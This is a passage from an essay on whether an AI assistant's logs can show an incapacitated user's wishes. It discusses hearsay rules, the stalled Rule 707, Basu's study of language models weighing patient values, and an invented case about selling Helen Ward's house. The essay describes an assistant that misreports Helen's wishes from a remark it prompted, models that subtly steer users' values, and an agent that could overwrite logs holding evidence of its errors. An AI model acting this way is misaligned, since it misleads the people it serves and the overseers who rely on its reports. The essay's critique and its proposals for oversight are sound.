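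Courts usually expect a lawyer to support the facts that make an exhibit relevant, but Johnson (2025) argues that the rule requires her to support only the claims she makes for it. On that reading, she could authenticate the log as the file a company stored under the principal's account, without proving who typed each line. She would still have to connect the lines to the principal before they could prove anything about the principal's wishes.

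The principal's words may also be hearsay. *Conroy* relied on New Jersey's exception for statements about a person's existing state of mind. The federal version, Rule 803(3), which appears in H2O's *803(3): State of Mind*, covers statements of intent or plan. It doesn't cover a statement of memory or belief used to prove the thing remembered or believed, unless the statement concerns the speaker's last will. The exception would therefore cover "I'm keeping the house for Nora," which states a plan. "Nora promised to move back" may help explain that plan, but it can't prove under this exception that Nora promised anything. State courts usually handle guardianship, and many have similar rules. Pennsylvania's is identical to the federal one, according to the comment in Pennsylvania Courts' *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* (2021).

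This exception makes the plan admissible as evidence of what she intended on the day she typed it. The possibility that she no longer intended it a year later affects how much weight the evidence deserves, not whether it is admissible.

The agent's own summaries and conclusions fit these rules badly. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. It proposed a new Rule 707 to address this. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the version published for comment would apply the reliability requirements for experts to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony from a human witness.

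In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to refer to artificial intelligence and to require, in all but exceptional cases, an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the draft note, judges would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. These questions are worth asking about a personal assistant whether or not the rule is adopted.

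Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. The committee declined to recommend it in May, and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee above it sent the rule back for further study in June. At a meeting on 15 October, experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

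It is also unclear whether the rule would cover an agent's claim about its principal's wishes. Daughters and friends testify about what a patient would want without being experts, so a lawyer could argue that the rule doesn't apply when software makes the same claim. The other side could answer that a daughter can explain how she knows, but an expert would have to explain the software's method.

The committee also has a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. Someone who alleged that generative AI had fabricated a log would have to present evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic. The draft would not help a daughter who suspected that somebody had retyped a few lines.

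These rules govern what evidence a court may hear, but an AI agent that can already sign for its principal might sell her shares without anyone going to court.

### Whether the agent uses what it quotes

Even a complete log helps only if the agent finds the relevant passage and gives it proper weight. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how four language models weigh a patient's stated values: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. He gave each model two cases based on real care notes, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. To each case he added either one of 12 short statements from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than its length, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. The models recommended treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. Testing every combination took 104 trials.

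The models acknowledged the patient's values every time. But the patient's stated values moved the ratings by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, or 13 to 27 per cent of the largest possible change. (Basu also gives a range of 3 to 7 per cent, which does not fit his other figures.) When the patient's values implied a direction, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved that way, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5 per cent of the time.

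When given no patient preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. That 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of the patients' own words on any model. If a company replaces the model behind an assistant after its user's stroke, the same log could lead to different advice.

Basu also tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive. Its ratings moved slightly less when it had to list the patient's values before reasoning and somewhat more when it had to score each treatment against several criteria, but none of the improvements was statistically significant.

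This was a small pilot in which Basu ran each combination once and the models rated their own advice. All four models are older than the best systems of autumn 2026. A small change can also be reasonable, since a patient's condition may leave few good options. But the result shows that an agent can quote a preference without being much influenced by it. An investigator could test for this by removing the quoted passage and running the agent again. If the recommendation stays the same, the passage was not the reason for it.

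Basu placed the patient's statement beside the case, but an assistant with years of conversations must first find the statement. The kidney study described earlier suggests that more material may not help much, because giving language models 20 of a person's past decisions barely improved their predictions. ACPAgent had far less to read than such an assistant would, and one participant still noticed that it recommended CPR even though she had indicated she would refuse it.

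Models can also influence the words they later quote. In the clinics that Hsu and colleagues observed in Taiwan, professionals said that most patients had never considered their own views about the end of life. The professionals' questions helped patients form a view as well as report one. Hsu's AI assistant asks similar follow-up questions and may have the same effect. Basu quotes a warning by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models might subtly steer patients "toward certain value hierarchies", and the nine reversals in Singapore may be an example.

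Prompted statements can still be useful evidence, since people often work out what they think by answering questions. But a judge needs to see both sides of the conversation, because "Yes, I suppose so" in reply to a leading question proves much less than the same view in a paragraph the user wrote unasked.

### Helen Ward's house

Consider an invented case. Helen Ward is 72 and lives alone in a house worth $400,000. Her assistant pays her bills, reads her mail and can sign documents for her. A stroke leaves her unable to follow a conversation, and her doctors can't predict whether she will improve. A buyer then offers $430,000 for the house if she accepts within ten days. The assistant recommends the sale and reports that Helen would want it. Its log contains four relevant entries:

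- Eighteen months before the stroke, Helen spent three afternoons on a plan to keep the house for her daughter, Nora. She asked what the roof and taxes would cost, concluded that she could afford them and sent the plan to her lawyer.
- Over the next fourteen months she refused three offers, the last of them four months before the stroke.
- Six weeks before the stroke, at 1.40 in the morning, she quarrelled with Nora by phone. The assistant asked whether she would feel freer without the house. She typed, "Sell it. Nobody wants it but me." The next morning she booked a roofer.
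- Three weeks before the stroke, the assistant updated its profile of her to say that she was unsentimental about property and open to selling.

*Conroy*'s factors were how old a statement is, how consistent the person was, how much thought she gave it, how mature she was and how specific her words were. The late-night remark is recent and specific, and Helen was certainly mature enough to mean it. But she was tired and angry, the assistant had suggested the idea, and within hours she was arranging to repair the house. The remark deserves little weight, but it deserves some because Helen may have realised during the quarrel that Nora didn't want the house. Somebody should ask Nora what she and Helen said.

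The plan is the oldest entry in the log and the best evidence of Helen's wishes. She spent three afternoons on it, checked that she could afford it and explained who it was for. Her lawyer's copy shows that nobody added it to the log later. But she may have pictured herself living at home in good health. If the plan doesn't mention the cost of a nursing home, it is less clear that she would have kept the house even if that meant worse care for herself.

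Her refusals to sell are consistent with the plan, and the buyers can confirm them. The refusals alone would be weaker evidence, because she might have been waiting for a better price or wanted to keep living there. It would also help to know whether the assistant had advised her to refuse.

The profile adds no evidence. If the assistant based it on the late-night remark, counting both would count the remark twice. If the assistant based it on something else, such as Helen giving away old furniture, it is evidence only of her attitude to furniture.

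An example with invented ratios illustrates how much this matters. The odds that Helen would want to sell start out even. The remark is twice as likely from someone who would want to sell. The plan is six times as likely from someone who would want to keep the house, and the refusals, which partly repeat the plan, are twice as likely from such a person. The odds that she would want to sell are then 2 to 12, a probability of about 14 per cent. Software that read only the last two entries in the same log, much as ACPAgent used only the latest round of answers, might treat the profile as a second remark. It would then get odds of 4 to 1 in favour of selling, or 80 per cent.

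The assistant's claim is therefore wrong on this record. Helen would probably want to keep the house for Nora as long as she could afford it. The assistant should let the offer lapse, keep paying the taxes and insurance, and give the full log to whoever has legal authority to act for Helen. Nora has a financial interest in the result, as Michael Schiavo did in his wife's case, but the evidence for the plan doesn't depend on Nora's memory. Someone should also check whether the company behind the assistant earns a commission on sales.

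### Three tests for an agent

*Conroy* required less proof of a patient's wishes when the burdens of treatment were greater. An agent could follow a similar scheme. It may carry out an act if there is clear evidence that the principal would want it. If there is only some trustworthy evidence, the act must also plainly benefit her. With no evidence, the agent may act only to prevent serious harm.

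| Evidence that she would want it | What the agent may do | Example from Helen's house |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Carry it out | Go ahead with the roofer she booked |
| Some | Act if it also plainly benefits her | Move idle savings to an insured account with better interest, as she once suggested |
| None | Prevent serious harm | Have the water shut off after a pipe bursts |

Schreiber's tests apply to an AI agent only by analogy. He wrote them for severely ill nursing-home residents near the end of life, and an agent gains no legal authority by following a version of them.

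The scheme also fails on Helen's house if applied literally. Her late-night remark is some evidence that she wanted to sell, and a price $30,000 above market value looks like a plain benefit, so the scheme would let the assistant sell. Two changes prevent this. First, "some evidence" has to mean that the record as a whole favours the act, so one helpful line isn't enough. Second, the agent should need clear evidence for anything it can't undo, unless waiting would cause serious harm.

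The error-cost formula from the Cruzan case supports the second change. If the agent wrongly sells the house, Helen loses her home and Nora probably can't buy it back. If it wrongly waits, Helen may lose the extra $30,000 but can still sell later. The agent should therefore have strong evidence before it sells. Modest evidence is enough for moving her savings, because the agent can move them back the next day if it was wrong.

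One objection is that this standard is too strict, because a log may be much better evidence than the human memories courts already accept. Relatives forget, contradict each other and favour their own preferences. Helen's log preserves the hour of her remark and the question that prompted it, details Robert Wendland's family could not have supplied. This is a good argument for using logs, but it doesn't require a lower standard, because better evidence will meet the same standard more often. Helen's log also records only what she typed, and a judge who has ten thousand of her messages may wrongly assume that nothing important is missing.

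A more serious problem is that doing nothing can also cause harm. Continuing treatment in the life-support cases at least kept the patient alive, but keeping an empty house loses money. Suppose taxes, insurance and upkeep cost $1,200 a month. No single month's bill is a serious harm, so an agent that considers one month at a time will never act. After three years Helen has spent $43,200, which she may have needed for her care. The agent should instead estimate how long her money will last and alert a human surrogate well before it runs out. If nobody takes over and the choice is between selling the house and losing it to unpaid taxes, the test for serious harm would permit a sale that Helen's plan opposes. Her plan would still be a reason to try renting the house or borrowing against it first.

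The hardest objection to answer is that the same agent stores the log, picks the passages that supposedly show what Helen wanted, and acts on them. The earlier cases kept these roles further apart. Michael Schiavo was a witness with an interest in the outcome, but he asked a judge to decide. Under *Conroy*, a guardian could weigh his own memories, but the attending physician and the ombudsman had to agree with him. An agent that misreads a log has no such check, and if it overwrites old entries with summaries, it may also destroy the evidence of its mistake.

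For large decisions, a person with no stake in the outcome should therefore read the original entries, including the agent's questions, and decide whether the evidence is clear. A second AI system could help find the passages, but it may repeat the same error if it runs on the same model. Human review takes time and exposes private conversations, so it is worthwhile for the house but hardly worth it for a phone bill that Helen had paid every month for years. The reviewer also needs a copy of the log that the agent can't alter, which Helen would have to arrange while she still has capacity. A witness like the one the participant in Singapore wanted to watch her train the agent could keep a dated copy of the answers.
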